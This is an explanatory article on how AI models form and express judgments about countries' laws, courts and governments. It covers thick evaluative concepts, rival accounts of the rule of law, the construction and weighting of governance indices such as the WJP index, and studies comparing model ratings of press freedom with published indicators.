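# How language models should judge countries' laws, courts and governments

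## What it means to judge a country's institutions

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT whether a country's laws protect tenants, whether its officials take bribes and whether its elections are fair. An assistant is a language model (a program that has learned to produce text by training on large amounts of it) that its developer has trained further to converse with people and help them. Its answers often go beyond description and make evaluative judgments, which are statements of how good, strong, fair or legitimate something is. Developers, governments and researchers disagree about whether an assistant should make such judgments and, if so, by what criteria, on whose behalf and in what words.

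A user might ask a yes-or-no question such as "Are the courts in this country independent?" That question contains at least four separate yes-or-no questions, and their answers can differ for the same country.

### Law, practice, standard, verdict

The user may want to know what is in the law, such as who appoints judges, how long they serve, and who can dismiss them. A lawyer can usually answer these questions in an afternoon by reading the constitution and the statute on courts, unless their interpretation is disputed. The answers may tell us little about the courts themselves. Under Article 112 of the 1936 Soviet constitution, judges were independent and subject only to the law, but the Moscow show trials of 1937 and 1938 took place while that constitution was in force.

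Judging how institutions perform in practice requires different evidence: how often courts rule against the government, whether officials obey when they lose, and what happens to the judges afterwards. Suppose a president has dismissed three judges, each within months of a ruling against a ministry. Court records and the official gazette can establish the rulings, dismissals and dates. The president's motive is harder to establish, and successful pressure on judges may leave no trace. Judges who rule for the government in 95 cases out of 100 may be afraid of it, or the government may only go to court when it has a good case.

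A user can also ask whether the courts meet a named standard, meaning a set of criteria for judging an institution. An obvious one for courts is the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Independence of the Judiciary* (1985), which a UN congress on crime adopted in Milan and the General Assembly endorsed later that year. According to the UN's summary, the principles cover the constitutional guarantee of independence, judges' freedom of expression and association, and how judges are selected, trained, given tenure, disciplined and removed. The UN says governments should respect them in "national legislation and practice", so checking a country against them requires both its statutes and its court records. If the justice minister can remove a judge by letter, without a hearing, the country falls short on removal.

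Evidence about whether a country meets the UN's 1985 Basic Principles on the Independence of the Judiciary covers only what those principles include. In 2019 the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers wanted the Bangalore Principles of Judicial Conduct added to them, and listed corruption among the clear priorities. A country could therefore do well by the 1985 standards while its judges broke rules of conduct that those standards leave out. Facts about courts also cannot show that the 1985 principles were the right standard to use.

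That leaves the judgment all things considered: are these courts good, or legitimate? Imagine judges who choose their own successors, answer to no minister and strike down a land reform that most voters wanted. They are about as independent as judges get. Whether that is a good thing depends on how much weight a person gives to majority rule against the protection of property, and two people who agree on every fact of the case can still disagree about it. Evidence could show that the reform would have fed more people, or fewer. It does not supply the weights. (The same split runs through the rule of law, which formal accounts tie only to the making and applying of law and substantive accounts tie to rights as well.)

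When a constitution guarantees a right that people don't have in practice, an assistant that replies "yes, the constitution guarantees it" is correct about the law but misleads a user who was asking about practice.

### Words that describe and judge at once

It is hard for assistants to state only the facts about a country's institutions and leave the judging to the user, because many of the ordinary words for institutions describe and evaluate at the same time. Philosophers call the concepts these words express thick concepts. Thin concepts, such as "good" and "wrong", evaluate but describe very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* uses the example of "selfish". Calling an act selfish implies both that it is bad in some way and that the agent put herself ahead of others. Bernard Williams, who gave thick concepts their name in 1985, described their application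 as both "guided by the world" and "action-guiding".

"Corrupt" fits this pattern well. The word applies to an official only if she has done something fairly specific with her office, and it condemns her when it does apply. "Independent" is a milder case. It is normally praise when said of a court, though not of a contractor, and a politician who resents the court's rulings will call the same arrangement "unaccountable". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Samuel Scheffler objected to Williams that "just", "fair" and "impartial" are hard to class as thick or thin, and he suspected that the difference was one of degree.

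"Authoritarian" describes a government that concentrates power and leaves its opponents little room, and people almost always use it as a reproach. Defenders of such a government prefer "stable" or "decisive", much as an atheist avoids the word "blasphemous" because he rejects the values it implies. In the encyclopedia's discussion of "chaste", people who object to the sexual morality behind the word avoid calling someone chaste, saying that she isn't, or asking whether she is, because even the denial and the question seem to imply approval of chastity. By the same reasoning, a supporter of one-party rule can object to even being asked "Is this government authoritarian?", because a plain "no" accepts that the label would have been a criticism.

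Even the question about law may involve evaluation. David Enoch and Kevin Toh have suggested that "legal" is a thick concept, which represents certain social facts and also involves a kind of endorsement.

An assistant might try to keep a word's description and drop its evaluation, but philosophers have argued since the 1950s over whether the two can be separated. Philippa Foot held that evaluation can follow from description alone, since anyone who accepts that a remark causes offence by indicating lack of respect cannot consistently deny that it is rude. A common reply, modelled on one by R. M. Hare, applies the same inference to "lewd", a word that many people reject. Anyone who accepted that something was an overt sexual display would have to accept that it was lewd, and so bad in a way. Yet people often accept the premise without condemning the display. On this view, a speaker can accept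 the description without the condemnation.

John McDowell, by contrast, argued against splitting a thick concept into an attitude and a neutral description that covers exactly the same cases. If this were possible, an outsider who did not grasp the attitude could learn from the description which new cases insiders would pick out, and McDowell thought that she could not. The word "corrupt" illustrates the difficulty. An outsider given the description "uses public office for private gain" will include every minister who draws a salary. If she is told to leave out lawful income, she will miss a ruling party that has legalised its own kickbacks. If she is told to look for *abuse* of office, she may start getting the cases right, but "abuse" is itself an evaluative term.

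Inseparabilists hold that thick concepts have no separate descriptive and evaluative parts. McDowell's argument does not fully establish this. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka, who think the parts are distinct, proposed in 2009 that the descriptive part can be incomplete. On their analysis, to call a distribution just is to call it good because of certain features it has, but the word's meaning does not specify which ones. "Corrupt" would then mean something like "bad because of certain features of how an official uses her office", and one would need values to identify those features. Pekka Väyrynen places the evaluation outside the meaning of such words, in what speakers normally take for granted when they use them.

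An assistant's developer doesn't have to settle this dispute. Philosophers on both sides can accept that thick words seldom have a neutral paraphrase covering the same cases, and this is enough to undermine the advice to "just state the facts". Even if the assistant avoids thick words, and the evaluation they carry, it still has to choose which facts to list. It has to decide, for example, whether to mention the three judges who lost their posts or the four hundred who kept theirs, and whether a high number of bribery convictions counts against a country or in favour of its prosecutors. Deciding which facts are relevant to judicial independence requires some view of what independence is for.

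Claims about courts can be more than opinion even if the concepts they use are inseparable from values. In *Thick Concepts and Impartiality*, Risjord, Khalifa and Millson (2025) accept that values can be inseparable from a concept. They deny that values must therefore enter the evidence for any claim that uses it, entitling people with different values to different results. They distinguish a definition, which fixes what falls under a concept, from the indicators that give evidence that a particular case meets the definition. Their example is "hypersegregation", which the sociologists Douglas Massey and Nancy Denton introduced in 1989. Values shaped the definition, since Massey and Denton wanted to capture the harms that build up when several kinds of residential segregation coincide. But the definition is numerical. A group is hypersegregated in a city if it scores at least 0.6, on scales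 from 0 to 1, on at least four of five measures. Rima Wilkes and John Iceland later applied this definition to the 2000 US census and found 29 metropolitan areas where Black residents were hypersegregated, two where Hispanic residents were, and none where Asian or Native American residents were. Someone who thinks segregation is harmless would get the same counts from the same data.

A similar method is possible for courts. An assistant could say that by "independent" it means, for now, that no judge has lost a post in the past ten years except after a hearing before other judges, and then report how many judges lost posts without one. A user might object that this misses what matters, but she would then have to argue for a different definition, and the count would still be correct. The method works best when the evidence resembles a census, and much of the evidence about courts does not.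 Researchers often ask experts how independent a country's judges are, which brings the thick concept back into the measurement.

### Whose judgment it is

Choosing a definition sets the standard for a judgment but leaves open on whose behalf the assistant is judging. A standpoint here means the person, public or body whose standard or interests a judgment adopts, and people can share a standard without sharing a standpoint. For example, two lawyers might both work from the UN's Basic Principles. One advises a foreign company that wants to know whether it could win a contract dispute, and the other defends a reporter who faces charges over an article about the president's family. The company's lawyer studies the commercial courts, finds judges with secure tenure and reports that the courts are independent enough. The reporter's lawyer studies the judges who hear security cases and reports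 the opposite, though neither lawyer has misread the principles.

Conversely, two citizens of one country may both speak for its public and want courts that serve it, but one may assess judges by the national constitution and the other by religious law.

Confusing the standard with the standpoint leads to fixes that don't solve the problem. If users complain that an assistant judges their country from a foreign investor's standpoint, replacing the UN text with the national constitution changes the standard but may not change the standpoint, because a foreign investor can also judge a country by its constitution.

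Thick concepts such as "corrupt" both describe and evaluate. Williams thought that such concepts have a point only within particular outlooks and practices. If local people see a wedding gift to a district official as a courtesy and foreigners see it as a bribe, anyone counting cases of corruption first has to decide whose use of "corrupt" to follow.

### How a language model comes to have a judgment

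A language model can produce a view of a country's courts even if no developer wrote one down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes how developers build such systems in stages. In pre-training, the model processes a huge amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, called weights, whenever its output is wrong. For a language model, the task is mostly to predict the next piece of text. The model learns in this way both which court is a country's highest and which adjectives tend to appear near the country's name, but the procedure doesn't label the first as fact and the second as evaluation. If most of the text about a country comes from foreign newspapers, the model will probably pick up their thick words, which describe and evaluate at once, along with their reporting. Developers influence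 the mix of text when they filter the data. Languages with little text in the data have less influence on the result, and models also perform worse in them.

Post-training then turns this base model into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of the answers they want and use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people prefer and penalises those that they don't. This stage strongly influences whether the assistant gives a verdict on the courts or a survey of opinions, and how bluntly it words its answer. Another form of reinforcement learning rewards answers that are verifiably correct, as in mathematics and programming. Nobody has a comparable check for "Are the courts independent?" unless someone first fixes a definition, so how the model answers depends heavily on the preferences of the people who rated its answers and on the developer's written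 guidance.

Some of that guidance is public, including *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave and which the company uses in training. On political subjects, it asks for balanced information and for neutral rather than politically loaded terminology "where possible". Often there will be no neutral substitute for "corrupt" or "authoritarian", or only one that makes the answer vaguer.

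The finished product may include parts beyond the model, such as web search, which can find news that a judge was dismissed last week. The model still selects what to use from the search results and puts it into words.

A newspaper columnist also has a background and an editor and uses thick words, but she is one voice among many, writes under a byline, and can be ignored by readers who distrust her. A widely used assistant may answer the question about courts for millions of people in many countries, including the country in question, and each of them sees only their own answer. Askell and colleagues conclude that its ways of responding "are more like policies than individual choices", and suggest imagining a thousand different people sending the same message. These might include a student with an essay due, an investor, an asylum lawyer, a defendant awaiting trial and one of the judges.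 Unless they say more about themselves, one default way of answering has to serve them all. If it nudges them, it could affect public opinion far more than any single commentator could. If it contains a mistake, the mistake recurs until someone at the developer notices. Vagueness recurs in the same way, and may fail people who need a clear answer, such as the defendant.

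## What rule-of-law and governance indicators measure

An assistant that gives millions of people the same default answer could rely on a published measurement instead of an impression from its training text. Organisations such as the World Bank publish indicators, scores that compare countries on a quality such as the rule of law or corruption. Researchers have used one such indicator, the World Press Freedom Index, to check the ratings that language models give. Someone has to define the quality before measuring it, and philosophers of law have disagreed for decades about how to define the rule of law.

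### Formal and substantive accounts

Formal accounts of the rule of law concern how a state makes and applies its law, whatever that law requires. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller introduced his version in *The Morality of Law* (1964) with a story about a king, Rex, who tries to reform his country's law and fails in eight ways. At first Rex has no general rules and decides each case individually. Then he writes a code but keeps it secret. His later rules are retroactive, unintelligible, contradictory or impossible to obey, or they change too often to follow. When he finally produces a decent code, he ignores it in his own judgments. Fuller's version therefore requires laws to be general, public, prospective, clear, consistent, possible to obey and fairly stable, and officials to follow them.

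Fuller thought a government that met these requirements would find it harder to do great evil. Joseph Raz did not assume this in "The Rule of Law and Its Virtue" (1977). He argued that the rule of law requires independent judges, fair hearings, accessible courts and limits on police discretion, because people can plan their lives around the law only if courts apply it. But he accepted that a state that practises racial segregation and religious persecution could, in principle, satisfy the rule of law better than any Western democracy. He compared the rule of law to the sharpness of a knife, which makes the knife cut better whether it is used for good or harm.

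Substantive accounts also require the law to protect rights. Tom Bingham, once Britain's senior law lord, defended such an account in *The Rule of Law* (2010). Raz could have accepted most of Bingham's eight principles, such as accessible law, fair trials and officials who stay within their powers. But Bingham also required adequate protection of fundamental human rights, though he conceded that not everyone agrees on which rights are fundamental.

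Raz and Bingham would disagree about a state that bars one ethnic group from its universities under a clear statute, which parliament published a year in advance and judges apply without taking bribes or orders. Raz would say that the statute is unjust but consistent with the rule of law. He worried that if the rule of law means the rule of good law, nobody can explain it without a complete social philosophy, and the phrase no longer names a distinct virtue. Bingham would say that the state violates the rule of law, because he could not accept that a state observes the rule of law while it savagely persecutes part of its people.

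W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that some concepts are "essentially contested". People agree that such a concept names something valuable and complex, and often agree on a model example, but they keep disagreeing, with good arguments, about what matters in it. Jeremy Waldron applied this idea to the rule of law in a 2002 article about the dispute over Florida's vote count in 2000, in which each side accused the other of betraying the rule of law. Waldron sees the two sides in such disputes as offering rival solutions to the same problem, which is how to make law rule instead of whoever holds power.

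If Raz and Bingham are describing two concepts, giving them separate names would remove some confusion, but both sides want the name "rule of law" because it carries praise. If Waldron is right, the builders of an index cannot discover the correct definition, but they can choose a defensible one and publish it so that readers who prefer another know what to discount.

### The World Justice Project's index, step by step

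The World Justice Project is an advocacy group based in the United States. Its index comes down mostly on Bingham's side. In the World Justice Project's *WJP Rule of Law Index 2025* (2025), the rule of law means a lasting system, resting on institutions and public commitment as well as on statutes, that secures four things: a government and private parties who answer to the law, just law, open government, and impartial justice that people can reach. Just law has to secure human rights as well as property and contracts. The World Justice Project calls this approach "thick", by which it means substantive. (This is not the philosophers' sense of the word.)

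The score combines eight factors. Three concern how the government is run: constraints on its powers, absence of corruption, and open government. The other five are order and security, fundamental rights, civil justice, criminal justice and regulatory enforcement. These factors divide into 44 sub-factors, such as whether courts effectively limit the government. The organisation also collects data on informal justice but leaves it out of the scores, because it has found no fair way to compare such systems across countries. So where people take land disputes to village elders, the score covers courts that many of them may never use.

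The World Justice Project based the 2025 edition of its Rule of Law Index on answers from more than 215,000 members of the public and 4,100 expert questionnaires in 143 countries and jurisdictions. Local polling companies usually interview about 1,000 people in each country. According to the *WJP Rule of Law Index 2025 Methodology* (2025), the poll has 127 questions about perceptions and 213 about experiences, such as dealings with officials. The experts are lawyers, academics and other practitioners who work in the country. Judges, prosecutors and other officials cannot take part. The experts answer every year, and some of their questions describe a hypothetical case in detail so that a lawyer in Peru and one in Norway judge the same facts.

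Staff turn each answer into a number from 0 to 1 and average the answers to each question within a country. Next they rescale the results by a formula known as min-max:

rescaled score = (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

If the lowest value is 0.2 and the highest 0.9, a country at 0.7 gets (0.7 − 0.2) ÷ (0.9 − 0.2), or about 0.71. The organisation uses 2015 as the base year, which keeps the scale steady from one edition to the next. It then averages questions into sub-factors, sub-factors into factors, and the eight factors into an overall score.

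Taking simple averages still gives some sub-factors more weight than others. Each factor makes up one eighth of the total. Order and security has only three sub-factors, so the absence of civil conflict makes up a twenty-fourth of the total, or 4.2%. Fundamental rights has eight, so freedom of religion makes up a sixty-fourth, or 1.6%. Freedom of expression is counted twice, once as a right and once as a check on government, under two sub-factors with identical descriptions, so it gets 3.6%. The World Justice Project says that equal weights for the factors allow for different definitions of the rule of law. But equal weighting is a compromise that neither Raz nor Bingham proposed. Someone who follows Raz would give several of the rights no weight, and someone who follows Bingham might give them far more than an eighth.

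The mix of evidence also varies by factor. Experts' answers supply 65% of the overall score, the public's answers 26% and outside data 9%. For order and security, experts supply only 11% of the score, and more than half comes from outside data. For civil justice, experts supply 94%, so a high score mostly means that a couple of dozen lawyers and academics think well of the courts.

Some of the evidence is old. The 2025 edition used public polls from 2017 for Singapore, Hong Kong and Ukraine. Singapore's was an online survey of 1,000 people. Hong Kong's was taken three years before Beijing imposed the National Security Law, and Ukraine's was taken before Russia's full-scale invasion. When a poll hasn't been repeated, most of the yearly change in a country's score has to come from the experts.

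Statisticians at the World Justice Project test whether a factor score has really changed by pooling a country's respondents from both years, drawing 100 random samples from the pool and measuring how much the score varies between them. They mark a change as significant if it passes a test at the 10% level. With 143 countries and eight factors, there are 1,144 comparisons, so about 114 would pass even if nothing had changed. An audit by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found the index statistically coherent and reliable, but that doesn't establish whether Bingham's account of the rule of law is right.

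### Three other ways to build a score

The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators combine existing scores and surveys from other organisations. One of the six indicators is "rule of law", which the Bank defines by how far people trust and obey society's rules, with emphasis on contracts, property rights, the police, the courts and the likelihood of crime and violence. A separate indicator, "voice and accountability", covers free expression and elections. The rule-of-law score alone therefore reflects something close to a formal account, with public order added.

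The original statistical model assumes that every source gives a noisy reading of one underlying quality:

source's score = a + b × (country's true level + error)

Here *a* and *b* adjust for each source's scale. The model estimates the typical size of each source's errors, largely from how well that source agrees with the others, and gives less weight to noisier sources. Each country's result has a margin of error, which shrinks as more sources cover the country. For years the World Bank set the world average to zero in each edition, so the scores could not show a worldwide decline. The Bank's *Rule of Law* (2025) data include a governance score from 0 to 100, under a 2025 revision that builds on the original method.

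The weakness of this design is that sources may agree because they share the same mistakes. If five consultancies read the same newspaper, the model will estimate that they are precise.

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, surveys experts directly and aims for at least five per question in each country. One question is how often the highest court merely follows the government's wishes in cases that matter to the government, on a scale from "always" to "never". Two experts who see the same court may choose different answers because one is stricter about what "usually" means. V-Dem's measurement model estimates each expert's strictness and reliability together with the quality of the court. To help separate strict experts from bad courts, V-Dem asks experts to rate the same imaginary countries and asks some experts to rate several real ones.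 The model produces a best estimate of the court's quality and a range of plausible values around it.

V-Dem's rule-of-law index covers whether officials obey the law and enforce it predictably and equally, along with corruption and access to justice. V-Dem measures freedom of expression in other indices, so its rule-of-law index is closer to Raz's account of the rule of law than the World Justice Project's index is.

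The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, commissioned an index for companies. *Global Rule of Law and Business Dashboard* (Long, Haugan and Liu, 2026) combines 12 existing sources into scores for 149 markets on five "pillars": transparency, predictability, stability, accountability and due process. It has no pillar for fundamental rights. The foreword describes the goal as markets where investors are welcome and governments honour contracts. This is the standpoint of a company lawyer studying commercial courts, and the business focus is clear from the title. An assistant risks misleading a reporter facing charges if it repeats a score without saying that it measures the rule of law for business.

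### Singapore under different weights

A country's rank in the World Justice Project's index can vary widely from one factor to another. In 2026, Singapore came 14th of 143 overall, first for order and security and second for absence of corruption (Lum, 2026, *Singapore rises to 14th spot in global rule of law ranking*). In 2022, when it came 17th of 140 overall, it ranked 3rd for order and security and 7th for regulatory enforcement, but 30th for constraints on government powers, 35th for open government and 39th for fundamental rights (World Justice Project, 2022).

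Because the index weights its eight factors equally, high scores on some can offset lower scores on others. Singapore's overall score in 2025 was 0.78, so its eight factor scores added up to about 6.24. It scored 0.93 for absence of corruption, according to the *Rule of Law Index* page of CPIB, Singapore's anti-corruption agency. It scored 0.94 for order and security in 2024, according to a table from the Hong Kong Police Force. If that score held in 2025, the other six factors averaged about 0.73.

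If order and absence of corruption count double, Singapore's total becomes (6.24 + 0.93 + 0.94) ÷ 10, or 0.81. If instead rights, open government and constraints on government count double, and Singapore averages 0.68 on those three (a figure chosen for illustration), the total becomes (6.24 + 3 × 0.68) ÷ 11, or 0.75. The difference between the two totals comes only from how much someone values each part. Other countries' scores would also change, so these totals do not translate directly into ranks.

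Singapore's standing varies further with what other organisations choose to measure. According to finews.asia's *Singapore tops global governance index* (2026), it came first for the fourth year running on the Chandler Good Government Index, which covers government capability and has pillars such as "Leadership & Foresight". The Heritage Foundation (2026), an American conservative think tank, defines "rule of law" as property rights, judicial effectiveness and government integrity, and judges that it is well respected in Singapore. On the Chamber's dashboard, Long and colleagues put Singapore 21st, with 78.0 out of 100. All 20 markets above it are also in the World Justice Project's index, so the lower place does not come from a longer list of countries. An index made for business can therefore rank a business-friendly state lower than an index that includes rights does, and looking up a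 ranking is more reliable than guessing it from the sponsor.

In November 2026, Singapore's Senior Minister K Shanmugam credited the rule of law with attracting foreign investment and building social harmony, according to AsiaOne's *Survival, trust and ‘the sanctity of contracts’* (2026). Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon said the same week that courts must keep the government within legal bounds but respect its mandate to make complex policy decisions, according to CNA's *Singapore’s rule of law balances individual rights with collective needs* (2026). Raz could agree with Menon, but a critic who wants courts to strike down more statutes would say Menon's remark explains why Singapore ranks lower on rights.

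Governments also choose which number to quote. Singapore's government has cited its ranking among the world's safest countries, and its progress since race riots killed 36 people in 1964, as evidence that human rights have improved. Safety from crime matters to people's rights, but the World Justice Project counts it under order and has a separate sub-factor on the right to life and security, which covers police violence and the treatment of dissidents and journalists.

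After the 2026 results, Hong Kong's government pointed out that Hong Kong, in 24th place, ranked above some Western countries that criticise its rule of law and human rights (Information Services Department, *法治指數香港排名前列*, 2026). It had made the same argument a year earlier (Hong Kong government, 2025). In the 2026 statement, it also cited Hong Kong's rise to seventh for order and security as a sign that national security laws had made the city safer, and acknowledged slightly lower places for fundamental rights and criminal justice. Critics of those laws mostly complain about rights and criminal trials, so the government cannot answer them by citing the overall rank.

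### Objections to the scores

Expert scores may follow a country's reputation more than its conduct. Andrew Little and Anne Meng made a well-known version of this argument about democracy in "Measuring Democratic Backsliding" (2024). They collected measures that require little judgement, such as how often incumbents lose elections, whether leaders evade term limits, and how many journalists governments jail. These measures showed little sign of a global decline in democracy over the previous decade, while expert-based indices showed a clear one. Little and Meng suggested that experts may have become more pessimistic as news coverage of backsliding increased. They also acknowledged that leaders may have found subtler ways to undermine democracy that their measures did not capture.

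Carl Henrik Knutsen and colleagues at V-Dem argued in the same journal that the supposedly objective facts also require judgement and leave out much of what democracy means. They found little evidence that V-Dem's experts had grown harsher over time. Michael Miller added that incumbents' election defeats are a poor guide within democracies, since a leader can weaken the courts and the press and still lose.

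The reply is stronger for courts than for elections. In 2012 Hungary's government lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which removed more than 200 of them at once. A count of judges dismissed for misconduct would have missed this, but any Hungarian lawyer knew about it. Still, Little and Meng's worry applies to the claim of a worldwide decline. The World Justice Project reported in 2026 that over 86% of countries had suffered a sustained five-year decline in at least one safeguard against authoritarian rule, and experts supply most of the evidence on those safeguards. Its surveyors also remind returning experts of their previous year's answers, which reduces random changes but may also make experts slow to revise old opinions.

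Critics also object to who the experts are and who pays them. In 2022 Sanjeev Sanyal and Aakanksha Arora wrote a working paper for the Indian prime minister's Economic Advisory Council on why India does poorly in three opinion-based indices, including V-Dem's. Some of these indices gave India scores close to those from the Emergency of the 1970s, when the government jailed opponents and postponed elections. Sanyal and Arora found this implausible and blamed vague questions and a handful of anonymous experts. They noted that the World Bank's indicators use such scores and in turn influence credit ratings, which affect what India pays to borrow. They wanted Indian think tanks to produce rival indices and break what they called a monopoly of Western institutions.

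The small number of experts per country is a fair criticism, but a limited one. The World Justice Project had about 29 expert questionnaires per country in 2025, and its 2026 total of 3,400 is about 24 per country. Polling a million citizens would be no better at detecting a minister's private phone calls to a judge. It matters more that the experts know the courts and judge independently of one another. V-Dem publishes uncertainty ranges, which widen when its experts are few or disagree. Anonymity is harder to defend because outsiders cannot check whether the selection of experts is slanted. But a lawyer in an authoritarian state may speak honestly only if nobody can trace her answers. The World Justice Project names the experts who agree to be named, and in 2025 there were three for China.

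The World Justice Project is funded by private donors, international organisations and government agencies, and says that they have no influence on the scores. It also says that funding alone has determined which countries it has added in recent years. India ranks 86th of 143 in the World Justice Project's 2025 index and 60th of 149 on the Chamber's dashboard. Both come from Washington, which suggests that the funder's nationality does not alone determine a country's rank. The broader charge of Western bias needs separate treatment.

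Manipulation is a more direct threat. The World Bank's Doing Business report ranked countries on how easy their rules made it to run a company, based mostly on questions about laws and procedures. In 2021 the law firm WilmerHale, hired by the Bank to investigate, reported that staff had altered China's data for the 2018 edition under pressure from senior managers. The change kept China in 78th place instead of 85th. The investigators also found irregularities in Saudi Arabia's data for the 2020 edition, and the Bank ended the series in September 2021. Data about statutes can be manipulated too, even though they seem safer than opinions, because someone has to decide how to code them and governments care about the result. The case also shows that a score is better protected when staff report problems internally and there are detailed data to check.

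Comparing several indices helps less than it seems to, because they share evidence. Transparency International's *Short Methodology Note* for its 2025 Corruption Perceptions Index lists 13 sources, including the World Justice Project and V-Dem. The World Justice Project checks its results against the Corruption Perceptions Index and V-Dem. Its executive director also sat on the advisory panel for the Chamber's dashboard. If all four rate a country as corrupt, an assistant should not present the ratings as four independent findings.

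### What a score allows someone to say

A score supports a claim that names the index, its date and what it measures, such as "Singapore ranked 14th of 143 in the World Justice Project's 2026 index, which counts rights as well as public order." Saying "Singapore has the 14th-best legal system in the world" goes beyond what anyone has measured. A score of 0.78 also doesn't mean that a country has 78% of the rule of law, because the number depends on where the scale begins and ends.

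An assistant should cite the part of the index that fits the question. Three of the World Justice Project's sub-factors are relevant to whether courts are independent. They measure whether judges limit the government, whether civil justice is free of improper government influence, and whether criminal justice is. The overall score mixes these with burglary rates and delays in issuing permits, so a defendant awaiting trial who is given only the overall rank doesn't learn whether the courts are independent.

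Claims about change also need care, because a change in method can look like a change in the countries. When Long and colleagues rebuilt the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's dashboard, they reconstructed the 2021 scores to separate the two (*Global Rule of Law and Business Dashboard Technical Appendix*, 2026). They then reported that conditions had worsened in 56.1% of countries. Claims about causes need other evidence. The World Justice Project says its index cannot establish causes, so Hong Kong's rise on the index's measure of order does not show that the city's security laws worked.

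Small gaps in rank often mean little. In the 2025 index, the United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore and Belgium ranked 14th to 17th, all with a score of 0.78. An assistant can say they scored about the same, but it has no good reason to say that Japan's rule of law is stronger than Belgium's.

Two countries' scores can differ significantly even when their margins of error overlap, though people often assume otherwise. Suppose country A scores 60 and country B scores 68, each with a standard error of 3. Their 90% intervals run from about 55 to 65 and from about 63 to 73, so they overlap. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of 3² + 3², or about 4.2. A gap larger than about 7 is then significant at the 10% level, so the 8-point gap between A and B is significant.

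If B scored 64 instead, its score would fall inside A's interval and the gap would not be significant. An assistant should then say that the index does not show which country is ahead. It should not call the two equal, since B might still be several points better. These margins cover only the errors that the statisticians modelled, such as chance differences in who responded, and not a mistake that all the experts share or the choice between Raz's definition and Bingham's.

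## How closely models' ratings match the indicators

An assistant can rate a country from what it absorbed in training, without looking up an index. Researchers compare such ratings with published indicators and call a close match accurate. A rating can be accurate in this sense and still be wrong. If the experts behind an index share a mistaken belief about Hungary's courts, a model that gets the courts right will score worse than one that repeats the mistake. A model could also get every relevant fact right and still score badly because it follows Raz's account of the rule of law while the index follows Bingham's. In *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, Weidmann, Faulborn and García call the gap between a model's rating and the experts' rating a "difference" rather than an "error", since nobody knows the true value.

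### Press freedom in 180 countries

Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues (2025), in *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom*, gave six models the questionnaire behind the World Press Freedom Index, which the campaign group Reporters Without Borders publishes every year. Two were American (ChatGPT and Gemini), two Chinese (DeepSeek and Qwen), one French (Mistral) and one Emirati (Falcon). Developers have since replaced all of these versions. The researchers asked each model 117 questions about each of 180 countries (for example, whether broadcast licensing in Cameroon is transparent) and told it to reply with only the letter of its answer. The best answer earned 100 points and the worst 0, with the others evenly spaced between them. The researchers compared the models' scores with the 2024 index.

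On average, all six models rated countries lower than the index did. The gap was about 17 points out of 100 for ChatGPT, Gemini and Falcon, 16 for Qwen, 12 for Mistral and 6 for DeepSeek. ChatGPT rated 97% of countries below their index score, and even DeepSeek did so for 71%. (The paper's abstract gives the highest share as 93%, which is Qwen's figure.) A 17-point gap can move a country into a lower category. Reporters Without Borders calls a country's situation "satisfactory" from 70 points and "problematic" below that, so a country with 75 points would drop a category.

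Loaiza and colleagues shuffled the order of the answers for 22 countries and still found that every model's ratings fell short of the index. However, they tried only one wording of each question, and the results changed with the form of the answer. When the models gave open-ended answers instead of letters, DeepSeek's fitted rating for an average country was about 13 points below the index and Falcon's was about 11 below, so DeepSeek was no longer the closest of the six. How harshly an assistant rates a country's press may therefore depend partly on whether the user asks for a letter or an open-ended answer.

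### Why freer countries lose more points

The shortfall was larger for countries with freer presses. Loaiza and colleagues fitted a line to the results from all six models:

model's rating − index score = a + b × index score

They report a slope, *b*, of −0.251. (One table labels the variable on the right as the model's own score, but the methods section uses the index score, and only the index score fits the table's other numbers.) Adding the index score to both sides gives:

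model's rating = a + 0.749 × index score

When the index score rises by 10 points, a model's rating rises by only about 7.5. The separate slopes for the six models average about −0.34, which would make the rise 6.6 points. The paper does not explain the mismatch.

The models differ a good deal in how closely their ratings match the index. On ChatGPT's line, a country with an index score of 20 gets a rating of about 10, and a country with a score of 90 gets about 67. On Falcon's line, the same countries get 28 and 50, so a harsh dictatorship is rated only 22 points below one of the freest countries in the world.

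Loaiza and colleagues think the training text is the cause. Journalists in free countries can and do report at length on censorship, bullying by owners and threats from ministers, while governments in unfree countries suppress such reports. The combined text would therefore contain a lot of criticism of Norway's press and little of Turkmenistan's. The researchers add that negative news spreads further than positive news, which would make the imbalance worse.

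This may well be true, but a slope below 1 is poor evidence for it, because a rater who simply guesses some of the time would produce one too. Suppose a rater agrees with the experts on three questions in four and picks at random on the rest. Random picks average 50 points, so a country with an index score of 90 gets 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 50, or 80, and a country with 20 gets 27.5. The free country loses 10 points and the unfree one gains 7.5, though the rater has never read a newspaper. A cautious rater who avoids extreme answers would show the same pattern. The questionnaire even helps: the Cameroon question offers "No opinion" as the third of five answers, and under the scoring rule the third answer earns 50. (Random errors in the index itself would also flatten the line.)

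Guessing cannot explain why ChatGPT rated nearly every country lower than the index did. Self-criticism by free presses cannot explain it either, because ChatGPT's line also puts the least free countries about 10 points too low. At most, self-criticism could explain why the freest countries lose a further 13 points. A better test would compare countries with the same index score whose presses publish very different amounts of criticism of their own countries. If Loaiza and colleagues are right, models should rate the countries with more published criticism lower. Their study did not measure how much critical text each country produces.

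### Does a model favour its developer's country?

Home bias is a model's tendency to rate its developer's country more favourably than its ratings of other countries predict. Loaiza and colleagues report it for five of the six models. The most striking case is DeepSeek, which rates China nearly 20 points above the index.

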